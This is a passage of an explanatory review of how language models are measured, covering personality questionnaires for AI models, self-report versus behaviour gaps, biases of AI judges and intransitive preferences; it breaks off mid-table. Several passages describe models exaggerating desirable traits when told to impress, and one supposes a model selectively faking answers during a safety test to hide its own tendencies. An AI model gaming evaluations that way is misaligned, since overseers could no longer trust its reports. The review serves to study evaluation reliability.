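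For their own experiment, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of the statements 30 times each, and averaged the ratings. A computer program then searched for the 30 pairs that minimized the largest desirability gap within any pair, while using each Big Five trait 12 times and each combination of two traits three times. The matching was very strict, with a largest gap of 0.18 points and an average gap of 0.03.

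When the nine models played their 50 invented characters and rated the statements, the instruction to make a good impression moved every model's scores towards the desirable end on every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The improvement was largest for the models that had exaggerated most on the rating scale.

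The matched pairs recovered the characters' intended profiles less accurately than ratings did, but the correlation between intended and estimated scores was still at least 0.50 for most models. Okada and colleagues therefore recommend matched pairs for audits and safety surveys, where something might push a model towards flattering answers, and ratings where there is no such pressure.

### How far the experiment supports the argument

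The reduction is large and appears in every model, but the count of 4 significant shifts out of 45 makes it look more complete than it is. Because each test uses only 50 characters and corrects for multiple comparisons, a shift has to reach roughly 0.5 on Okada and colleagues' scale to count as significant. They regard only shifts up to 0.2 as negligible, so some of the other 41 could still matter in practice. They also acknowledge that some models continued to exaggerate.

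Their scale also differs from that of most human studies, because they divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the individual shifts rather than that of the scores. Suppose faking raises scores by half a standard deviation on average, which gives 0.5 on the usual human scale. If the standard deviation of the characters' individual shifts is only a quarter of that of the scores, the paired figure is 2. One model following the same instruction for 50 characters may well produce such uniform shifts, so the similarity between the models' figures and human ones is weak evidence about whether models or people fake more.

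Noise pushes the paired figure the other way, because random errors make the individual shifts more variable. The models gave 60 answers in the rating format and only 30 in the paired format, so the paired scores are probably noisier. This noise may explain some of the apparent resistance to faking and some of the poorer recovery of the profiles.

The design of the pairs also explains part of the result. In 12 of them, one statement is positively keyed and the other negatively, which normally helps to reveal a respondent's overall level. But all 12 include a statement about neuroticism, the one trait for which a low score is desirable. If we reverse its scores and call it emotional stability, both statements in every pair are keyed in the same direction. The effect on the scores therefore largely cancels out when a respondent exaggerates all five desirable traits equally, and also when a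 respondent actually has higher levels of all five.

After the reversal, the characters' traits correlated at about 0.31 on average by design. By Clemans's formula, even purely ipsative scores could then correlate with the true scores at up to about 0.74. A recovery of 0.50 or 0.60 could therefore come entirely from the order of the traits within each character, so it is no evidence that the pairs revealed how high a character's traits were overall.

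Okada and colleagues also calculated the recovery figures from the honest answers. Their experiment shows that matched pairs can measure an honest character tolerably well and that the scores move little when the model is told to impress. It doesn't show that the choices still reflect the character's traits under that instruction, which the argument also requires. A model could even avoid choosing by answering that both statements fit "about the same". Comparing the faked answers with the characters' known profiles would settle whether the answers still reflect the traits.

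Another problem is that the desirability ratings came from two of the nine models that answered the questionnaire. Their ratings of 100 single adjectives had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, but Okada and colleagues had no human ratings of the statements themselves. Relying on the models' ratings may not matter much for resisting exaggeration by a language model, because the statements need to look equally good to the respondent. It matters more for the other seven models, and for anyone who wants to give the same questionnaire to people.

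The raters judged what is desirable in an adult, whereas a model answering as itself has the role of an AI assistant. One item pairs "Don't talk a lot" with "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists", which have nearly equal ratings of 4.98 and 4.90. But a model trained to avoid political opinions will probably reject the second statement whatever its personality. A questionnaire for AI assistants would need ratings of what is desirable in an assistant, just as one for accountants needs ratings for accounting.

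Finally, the models were told to play a person who wants to impress, so the results show what a model can do on request. A model hiding one of its own tendencies during a safety test might fake selectively, by working out which answers the testers hope for. Matching the paired statements on general desirability does not prevent this if the testers' purpose makes one statement clearly safer than the other.

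### Six models without an instruction to fake

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, had earlier compared the two formats on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models described their own "nature as an AI" instead of playing characters. They rated 120 statements one by one and also ranked them in blocks of three. Both formats gave high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and low scores for neuroticism. The rankings separated the traits more clearly, with conscientiousness well above agreeableness in most models and extraversion much lower than in the ratings.

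Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that the rankings are closer to the models' real characteristics because they reduce the influence of social desirability. Their experiment can't confirm this, since it had no condition in which the models tried to impress and no known profiles to check the rankings against. Ranking itself also spreads trait scores apart, because a model can't put two statements first. Statements in the same block could differ in desirability by up to two points on a ten-point scale, a far looser standard than Okada and colleagues' 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

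They also report that most of the models answered more consistently in the forced-choice format. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.92 for consistency with rankings and 0.73 with ratings. The two scores measure different things, so the higher one is no reason to consider rankings more reliable. For rankings, they presented each block in all six possible orders and counted how often the model kept the same preference within each pair of statements. This index can't fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would get about 0.66. For ratings, they compared a model's answers to positively and negatively keyed statements about the same trait. A model that marked the middle of the scale every time would get a perfect 1.

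### From self-description to behaviour

An AI model may describe itself wrongly even if it doesn't flatter itself. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that AI models have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered each question 30 times, and their answers were highly consistent. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of these replies for the same habits.

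The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but even that was uncertain because there were only 25 models. For guardedness, meaning caution and refusals, the correlation was −0.14, although people could judge this habit more reliably than any other. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the human raters found it much more guarded.

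The models must have misdescribed themselves to different degrees or in different directions, because exaggerating their good habits by the same amount would have left their order, and so the correlation, unchanged. Contreras used rating scales for the main questionnaire. Matched pairs might do better by removing the differences in flattery, but they can't add information that a model's self-description lacks. In a smaller set of questions, the models chose among four responses to a scenario. The ranking from these choices was unrelated to the ranking from the ratings, with an average correlation of −0.07, so changing the format can change the ranking without making it more accurate.

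Models' answers about themselves sometimes predict their behaviour better when the questions are more specific. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their Big Five traits and about their intentions in particular tasks, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game, and tested whether run-to-run differences in a model's answers predicted its behaviour in the same conversation. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, in line with *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which found that models' stable self-reported traits do not consistently predict what they do. Answers about specific intentions and attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and 0.22 for the card game.

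Some of this agreement arose because the model's earlier answers were still in its context. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy, while honesty and implicit bias remained partly predictable. For implicit bias, the link was negative. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, runs with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped answers (r = −0.59).

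Anyone who builds a desirability-matched questionnaire for AI models therefore has to check it against records of what the models do, and it matters who rates those records. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of themselves as adaptable and engaged had a correlation of 0.53 with other language models' ratings of that behavior, but only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who relied on language models for the check would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

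## Biases of judges: what a comparison cancels and what it strengthens

A language model that judges other models' answers has no score of its own to inflate, but it may still favour an answer because it is long, sounds confident or comes first. Comparing two answers completely removes one kind of bias but can give other kinds more influence on the verdict.

### Leniency and surface features

Suppose that a judge's rating of an answer is a sum of three parts:

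rating = q + L + bx

Here q is the answer's quality, L is the judge's leniency, and x is a surface feature, such as length in hundreds of words. The number b is the bonus the judge gives for each unit of the feature. When the judge compares two answers, the verdict depends on the difference:

rating₁ − rating₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + b(x₁ − x₂)

Leniency cancels, as it does between the statements in a questionnaire, but the length bonus cancels only if the answers are equally long. Suppose b is 0.5, the first answer has a quality of 6.0 and 200 words, and the second has a quality of 5.8 and 300 words. The first is better by 0.2 points, but the second gains 0.5 from its extra 100 words and wins by 0.3, whether the judge is lenient or severe. If the second answer's quality were 4.8, the first would win by 0.7. The length bonus therefore changes the winner mainly when the answers are close in quality.

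Ratings contain the same bonus, but comparing answers can increase its effect in two ways. First, a judge who has to pick a winner turns a lead of 0.3 points into a full win, whereas on a whole-number scale both answers might get a 6. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, two GPT judges named winners although their own ratings of the two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average. Second, seeing two answers side by side may draw attention to a difference in length or tone, which would make b itself larger.

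The psychologists' main argument for asking judges to choose rather than rate, that it cancels leniency, is weaker for a single AI judge than for a crowd of people. Arena's visitors differ in severity and each sees only a few answers, so if they gave ratings, a model whose answers happened to go to severe visitors would look worse than it is. A single language model that rates every answer with the same prompt is roughly equally lenient to all of them, which moves all the scores together and leaves the ranking intact even without comparisons.

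Comparing answers also introduces position bias, which ratings of single answers can't have. If coming first adds p points to an answer's score, then, apart from random error, the first answer wins when (q₁ − q₂) + b(x₁ − x₂) + p is above zero.

### Position bias

The size of p varies greatly between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions with answers from several models and verdicts from people. Every pair was presented in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of this, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The last two gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so high consistency doesn't show that a judge ignores position.

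Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove position bias either. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models show almost no position bias in multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents. Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would each be off by less than 5 points as judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 3.8, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4.

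An average close to 50 percent can also hide a lot of position bias, because a judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was off by only 3.7 points in that test. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping two news summaries changed this model's preference in at least 24 percent of pairs. The figure reached 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

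The direction of the bias depended more on the layout of the prompt than on the judge. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the two summaries, but favoured the second when the article came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Position bias also depends on the task, so a low figure on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low figure on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose the second summary both times. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports negligible position bias in five judges, but its test used two identical answers and allowed ties, so the judges could call them equal.

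If p were constant, always putting the tested model first and the baseline second would do limited harm, because every tested model would get the same advantage. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this advantage for 12 systems, using 24 questions and four judges. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often in first place than in second, but the advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one. A fixed order can therefore change the ranking as well as the win rates.

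### Length, formatting and language

Zarei and colleagues' judges preferred the longer of two summaries in 74 percent of decided comparisons. This alone doesn't prove a bias, since a longer summary can contain more of the article. Soumik tried to keep the content constant. In one set of pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another, the same content appeared once as plain prose and once in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. The table gives the percentage of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the percentage for the other one, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

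| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and each length score comes from only 50 pairs. Still, the differences are large enough to show that b varies by judge. Padding helps an answer when Llama is the judge and slightly hurts it when Claude is.

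Norman and colleagues reported almost no length bias in their 21 judges, including the Llama and Gemini models in the table. They correlated the difference in length between real MT-Bench answers with the verdicts, and no correlation exceeded 0.011. But this method doesn't separate a judge's preference for length from the effects of everything else that varies with length. If longer answers tend to be more complete, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, so a figure near zero is hard to interpret. Padding one answer and leaving the other unchanged is a cleaner test of b.

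Language can also act as a surface feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven judges exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and told them to ignore the language of the answers. In one experiment, one answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. A judge showed a bias towards English if it chose the right answer more often when that answer was in English than when the wrong answer was. Most judges showed this bias when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always preferred the English answer, while M-Prometheus 14B nearly always preferred the answer in the language of the question.

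Zhou and colleagues also checked whether judges simply prefer text that is predictable to them. Predictability explained part of the preference, but language still mattered with predictability held constant, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

When both answers were in the same language, the language bonus cancelled, as the formula implies. The judges were still less accurate in Swahili and Yoruba than in European languages, and some did little better than guessing. Comparing two Yoruba answers can cancel a judge's bias against Yoruba, but it can't make up for a poor understanding of the language. Ratings don't avoid the problem either, since earlier studies that Zhou and colleagues cite found lower ratings for answers in less common languages.

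### Distracting the judge on purpose

The strongest evidence against comparisons comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). They first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts, and the judge evaluated the answers again. In the rating format, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preference flipped.

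| Judge | Assertive, comparison | Wordy, comparison | Flattering, comparison | Average, comparison | Average, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 37.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.0 | 35.5 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 25.5 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 8.9 |

Tripathi and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results, so a preference for the answer shown first can't explain the gap. Larger judges did no better overall than smaller ones. Some of the flips may be reasonable, because a more confident or elaborate answer can also be easier to follow or more useful. MT-Bench has no answer key to check them against.

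A second experiment used a clearer standard. Each request came with three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program could check whether an answer followed them. When two answers followed all three, judges rated them equally in 85 to 93 percent of cases but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons. Giving an assertive tone to an answer that broke one or two instructions made comparisons much less accurate but left ratings about as accurate as before. The ratings still detected broken instructions, so they weren't stable merely because they were coarse. In the formula, b seems to have been larger when the judge saw both answers.

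Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. These models rose considerably in the ranking from comparisons, but the ranking from ratings changed less.

### Contests with known answers

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about comparisons. They took five benchmarks with known answers, removed the options from multiple-choice questions, and collected written answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark. They then gave OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b pairs of answers without the solution, and it chose the one it was more confident was correct. They turned these choices into Bradley–Terry scores and compared the resulting ranking with the models' actual accuracy.

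On four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, graduate-level science and other reasoning tasks, the rank correlation was above 0.9, and 6 to 9 percent of model pairs were in the wrong order. On the fifth, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, 20 percent of pairs were in the wrong order. That is still impressive, given that the judge itself could answer only 4.9 percent of these questions. When the same judge instead marked each answer as correct or incorrect, 38 percent of pairs were in the wrong order.

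The advantage over direct grading depends on the judge. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation with true accuracy on SimpleQA. The correlation is 1 if every pair of models is in the right order, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Ranking from comparisons | Ranking from direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
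| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Three of the four weak judges ranked models better by comparing answers than by grading them directly, while the one strong judge did better by grading. Phi-4 did terribly as a grader because it marked most refusals to answer as incorrect, which hurt models that admit when they don't know something. Remeli and Hardt had removed refusals from the comparisons, so the two formats weren't tested on quite the same task. But Phi-4 also ranked models much better by comparing than by grading on the other four benchmarks.

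Gemma was an extremely lenient grader and marked 91 percent of the attempted answers correct. It still ranked the models well, because it gave its few "incorrect" marks mostly to the worst ones. One judge's leniency can therefore leave the order intact even without comparisons.

Correcting for answer length, formatting and a preference for models from the judge's own developer changed the rankings only slightly. This is surprising because in about 58 percent of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them on correctness. A ranking based only on these comparisons still correlated at 0.68 with accuracy, compared with 0.80 for a ranking based on all comparisons.

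One reason is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model fails to stop after its answer and repeats itself. They added echo to answers in 500 pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, and had o3 judge them. The first answer won 65 percent of the time when neither answer had echo, 29 percent when it had echo, and 81 percent when its opponent did. In 108 pairs with exactly one right answer, echo had no clear effect. As the formula predicts, a surface feature decides the result when the answers are equally good and hardly matters when one is clearly better. Because models that echo tend to be less accurate, the judge's bias against echo moved the ranking toward the correct order.

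### Single verdicts and whole rankings

Tripathi and colleagues mostly counted individual verdicts after giving the losing answer an attractive feature, whereas Remeli and Hardt averaged thousands of verdicts on answers that nobody had altered to impress the judge.

Suppose model A is better than model B by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it should win 62 percent of the time, and the judge adds 0.6 to the more assertive answer. If each model is more assertive on half of the questions, A wins 75 percent of the questions where it is more assertive and 47.5 percent of the others. Its overall win rate is 61 percent, so the bias changes many verdicts but barely affects the score. If B is more assertive on every question, A wins only 47.5 percent and ranks below B, and adding more questions will not correct the error.

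Averaging removes surface differences that vary from question to question, but keeps those that belong to a model's usual style. These did little damage in Remeli and Hardt's data, partly because some of them correlated with accuracy and partly because the models differed considerably in ability. Remeli and Hardt had left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, although adding these back on one benchmark lowered the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82. Tripathi and colleagues created the least favourable case, in which style favours the weaker models, by restyling all the answers of the weakest models.

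Remeli and Hardt's result supports using comparisons, even with a weak judge, to rank ordinary models on questions with right answers, the only kind they studied. They did not test models optimized to win comparisons, so the result gives much less assurance about a public leaderboard that developers are trying to climb. It also gives little assurance about training on a judge's individual verdicts, because training rewards whatever features win.

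### Ratings with decimals

Comparisons outperform ratings partly because the ratings are asked for crudely. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models judge political texts for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in Congress. When asked for a score from 1 to 9, the models used only a few of the numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8. Comparisons produced better measurements than these scores.

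Licht and colleagues then used the probability that the model assigned to each possible score. A model that puts 60 percent on 6 and 40 percent on 7 gets a score of 6.4, so two texts that would both have received a 6 can now differ. With this change and five worked examples in the prompt, ratings matched or beat comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the rank correlations with human judgments were:

| Property | Comparisons | Weighted ratings |
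|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The human reference scores came from comparisons, so the test was hardly biased towards ratings. However, comparisons often recovered the distances between texts better, so the best format depends on whether the researcher needs those distances or only the order. Licht and colleagues note that people judge such texts more accurately by comparing them. One model with one prompt probably applies a scale more evenly than a group of people, which may be why it gains less from comparing.

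With several judges, comparisons regain some of their advantage. In Anand's data, six current models rated answers from 0 to 5 and disagreed about which systems deserved high ratings. This disagreement limited a single judge's reliability to between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the questions, no matter how many questions the judge saw. For comparisons the limit was about 0.99, although this estimate comes from the small experiment on position. High agreement doesn't rule out bias, since judges who all like Markdown will agree that a model that uses it is better.

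### Swapping the order

The simplest remedy for position bias is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge reports probabilities, averaging the log-odds for the same answer removes p, because p has opposite signs in the two runs. If the judge only names a winner, evaluators usually keep the verdict when both runs agree and record a tie when they don't.

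The close verdicts that this rule discards contain little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on a benchmark with known correct choices. Verdicts that changed with the order had been right 47 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance, compared with 60 to 69 percent for verdicts that stayed the same. Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "Equal" and had them reflect on each criterion separately, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent.

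Anand audited papers that compare systems with an AI judge and found that only about 16 percent controlled for the order in which the judge saw the answers. The median improvement in win rate such papers claimed was 7.0 percentage points, less than the 8.6 points a system gained from having its answer shown first.

Swapping does nothing about length or style, because an answer keeps its length when it changes places.

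### Equalizing length or modelling it

Evaluators can control for surface features much as questionnaire designers control for desirability, by matching the two options on those features. Zarei and colleagues asked for summaries one-tenth as long as the article. A program counted the words and sent each summary back for rewriting until it was within 10 percent of the target. The average difference in length between winners and losers fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74 to 57 percent. Position still decided many close contests between these matched summaries, which are the source of the high flip rates above.

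Matching answers by length works when the evaluator sets the task, but it changes what the models produce. A model that writes good long answers and poor short ones will look worse than it does to its users. Arena also can't make models revise their answers to equal length, because its visitors vote on what the models normally write.

The alternative is to leave the answers alone and estimate b. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this as "style control" in August 2024. They added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model, which for length alone gives

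log-odds that 1 beats 2 = s₁ − s₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)/(x₁ + x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the lengths of the two answers, and c and the scores are estimated together from the votes. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The full version also includes headings, bold type and lists.

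The statistical model can separate length from ability because each AI model's answers vary in length. If an AI model beats the same opponents more often when its answer is relatively long, the estimate of c rises. The adjusted score describes how the AI model would do against answers of the same length and style. In the 2024 data, length had by far the largest effect. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

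AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how the difference in length between two answers affects the AI judge's choice. It then predicts how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

### When length is part of the quality

These corrections assume that the feature is separate from quality, which is often only partly true. A solution to a mathematics problem that explains each step is longer and may also be better. When such answers win, the regression attributes some of the effect of their quality to their length, so a model that writes thorough explanations scores lower than it deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't rule this out and propose randomized trials.

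Soumik's experiments show how such trials could separate the two. Some pairs tested padding, and others contained a complete answer and a version of it cut off partway. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time, even Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred answers without padding. A correction based on length alone would not distinguish padding from the words that complete an answer.

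People's preferences provide a standard for how much formatting should count. Two people who compared 30 of Soumik's formatted and plain answers chose the Markdown version 57 percent of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it in 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. If a judge is supposed to stand in for users, its bias is only how much more it favors formatting than they do, and removing the whole effect of formatting would overcorrect. Two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to measure that difference precisely.

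On Arena the users vote, so their taste for formatting is a real preference. Whether to correct for it depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a chatbot may want to know which one people like, style included, but a researcher comparing models' knowledge wants the effect of style removed. The list of features that evaluators correct for has grown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, which matters to users but isn't part of an answer's text.

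## Intransitive choices: noise, several criteria, or no ordering at all

A judge that ignores length, formatting and position can still make intransitive choices, such as preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking is consistent with all three preferences, but the Bradley–Terry model still gives each answer a score, so the leaderboard doesn't show the cycle. Such cycles can come from noise, from a change of criteria, or from pooling several consistent orderings, and each cause needs a different response.

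### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Because choices vary from one occasion to the next, choice theorists define transitivity in terms of win rates. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Three conditions each set a minimum for how often A must then beat C.

| Condition | How often A must beat C | Example: A beats B 60%, B beats C 80% |
|---|---|---|
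| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least half the time | 50% or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | more often than in the closer of the other two contests, unless all three win rates are equal | more than 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two contests | 80% or more |

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) matches each condition with a type of utility model. Strong transitivity holds if every option has a position on one scale and the win rate depends only on the two positions, as in Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V. The other two types divide the gap in utility by a measure of how hard the pair is to compare. For the same gap in utility, a buyer chooses more randomly between two laptops with different operating systems, speeds and storage than between two that differ only in colour, because the first pair is harder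 to compare.

If difficulty behaves like a distance, the difficulty of comparing A with C can't exceed the sum of the difficulties of comparing A with B and B with C, and moderate transitivity follows. If each pair can have any difficulty, only weak transitivity is guaranteed. Even then, the options have a single ordering, and the better option in each pair wins at least half the time. A true cycle of majorities violates weak transitivity.

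### How consistent voters produce a cycle

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet described how a group can produce a cycle even when every member has a consistent ordering. Suppose a third of the voters support each of three orderings.

| Ordering | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Win rate | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

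Each option wins two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other, or half overall. Bradley–Terry therefore gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would think the voters were indifferent, although every voter has firm preferences.

The same arithmetic applies to a single person or AI model whose ordering changes between occasions. In what choice theorists call a mixture model, the chooser draws an ordering at random for each choice and follows it. The table shows a limit on what any such mixture can do. Every ordering has at least one "yes" and at most two, because three would form a cycle and none would form a cycle in the other direction. Averaging over orderings gives the triangle condition:

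1 ≤ P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

Condorcet's voters reach the upper limit exactly. A cycle in which each option beats the next 90 percent of the time has a sum of 2.7, so no mixture of orderings can produce it. Si also derives a limit of 2.5 for a mixed population whose members only have to satisfy weak transitivity. Such a population can't produce the 90 percent cycle either.

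With up to five options, some mixture fits the choices whenever every set of three options meets the triangle condition. With more than five, the choices must meet further conditions. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that choices can satisfy weak transitivity without fitting a mixture, and vice versa.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Strongest transitivity condition met | Sum for the triangle condition | Does some mixture fit? |
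|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 58% | 61% | moderate | 1.81 | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | weak | 2.20 | no |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | none | 2.00 | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | none | 2.70 | no |

The first row comes from an experiment with snacks that Si reanalyses, where A is KitKat, B is M&M's and C is Fruit Snacks. Strong transitivity would require KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks at least 84 percent of the time, but it did so only 61 percent of the time. Si shows that a population in which nobody hesitates could produce the same figures, so the result doesn't have to mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. In this population, 58 percent rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 39 percent put Fruit Snacks first, and 3 percent put KitKat first and M&M's last. No mixture of such people can explain the second row, but one chooser who finds A and C hard to compare could.

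### Cycles in human choices

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reported the classic human example. Participants chose between pairs from a series of gambles in which the prize shrank slightly as the chance of winning grew. Some participants took the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the series, since the chances looked nearly the same. They took the better chance when the gambles came from opposite ends, where the chances clearly differed. Their choices formed a cycle because the deciding criterion depended on the pair.

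Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that many reported cycles are noise. An experimenter sees only a limited number of choices per pair, so an observed majority may differ from the true one. If someone is indifferent among three items, there are eight equally likely combinations of observed majorities, and two of these are cycles, so chance alone produces a cycle 25 percent of the time. A person whose ordering changes may also violate weak transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference.

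Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) applied this reasoning in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study of brain activity. They objected that its index of intransitivity was not based on a model of choice, and reclassified its participants using weak transitivity and the mixture model. The review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses by Regenwetter and colleagues in which violations of transitivity were relatively rare in both humans and animals. The title of another study using the mixture model, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, suggests that choices can vary and still be transitive.

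A cycle too strong for any mixture of orderings can also come from a judge who applies a consistent rule. If the three orderings in the voting table belong to accuracy, clarity and brevity instead of three groups of voters, a judge who picks one criterion at random for each comparison produces the cycle with win rates of two thirds, which fits the mixture model. A judge who always checks all three criteria and chooses the answer that wins on two of them produces the same cycle with certainty. The three win rates then sum to 3, which is too high for the mixture model.

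### Breaking strong transitivity without a cycle

Random utility models satisfy strong transitivity when they add independent errors with the same distribution to fixed scores, but they can violate it when the errors are correlated. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) states that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This is true under the paper's definition, which includes only models with independent, identically distributed errors, but false under the broader definition that choice theorists also use, which allows utilities to have any joint distribution.

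Take four AI models, W, X, Y and Z, with typical utilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. All errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. X is a new version of Y, and their errors correlate at 0.9, which is deliberately high. The other errors are independent. Thurstone's law then gives these win rates:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 56% | 64% | 69% |
| X | | 75% | 64% |
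| Y | | | 56% |

W beats X more than half the time and X beats Y 75 percent of the time, so strong transitivity would require W to beat Y at least 75 percent of the time, but it does so only 64 percent of the time. The majorities still all fit the order W, X, Y, Z. The unusually decisive Arena votes between related models also violate strong transitivity without disrupting the order. Jointly normal utilities can't produce a cycle of majorities, because the option with the higher typical utility always wins more than half the time.

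The example also shows why strong transitivity matters for benchmarks with a fixed baseline. If Y is the baseline, X ranks above W, with a win rate of 75 percent to W's 64 percent. If Z is the baseline, W ranks above X, with a win rate of 69 percent to X's 64 percent. Under strong transitivity, the choice of baseline can't change the true order, because a model with a higher position has a higher win rate against every opponent.

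### Cycles in a judge's verdicts

Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, which uses a fixed baseline. They took three models' answers to the same instruction and had a judge compare all three pairs in both orders. The table shows the share of instructions on which the combined verdicts formed a cycle.

| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
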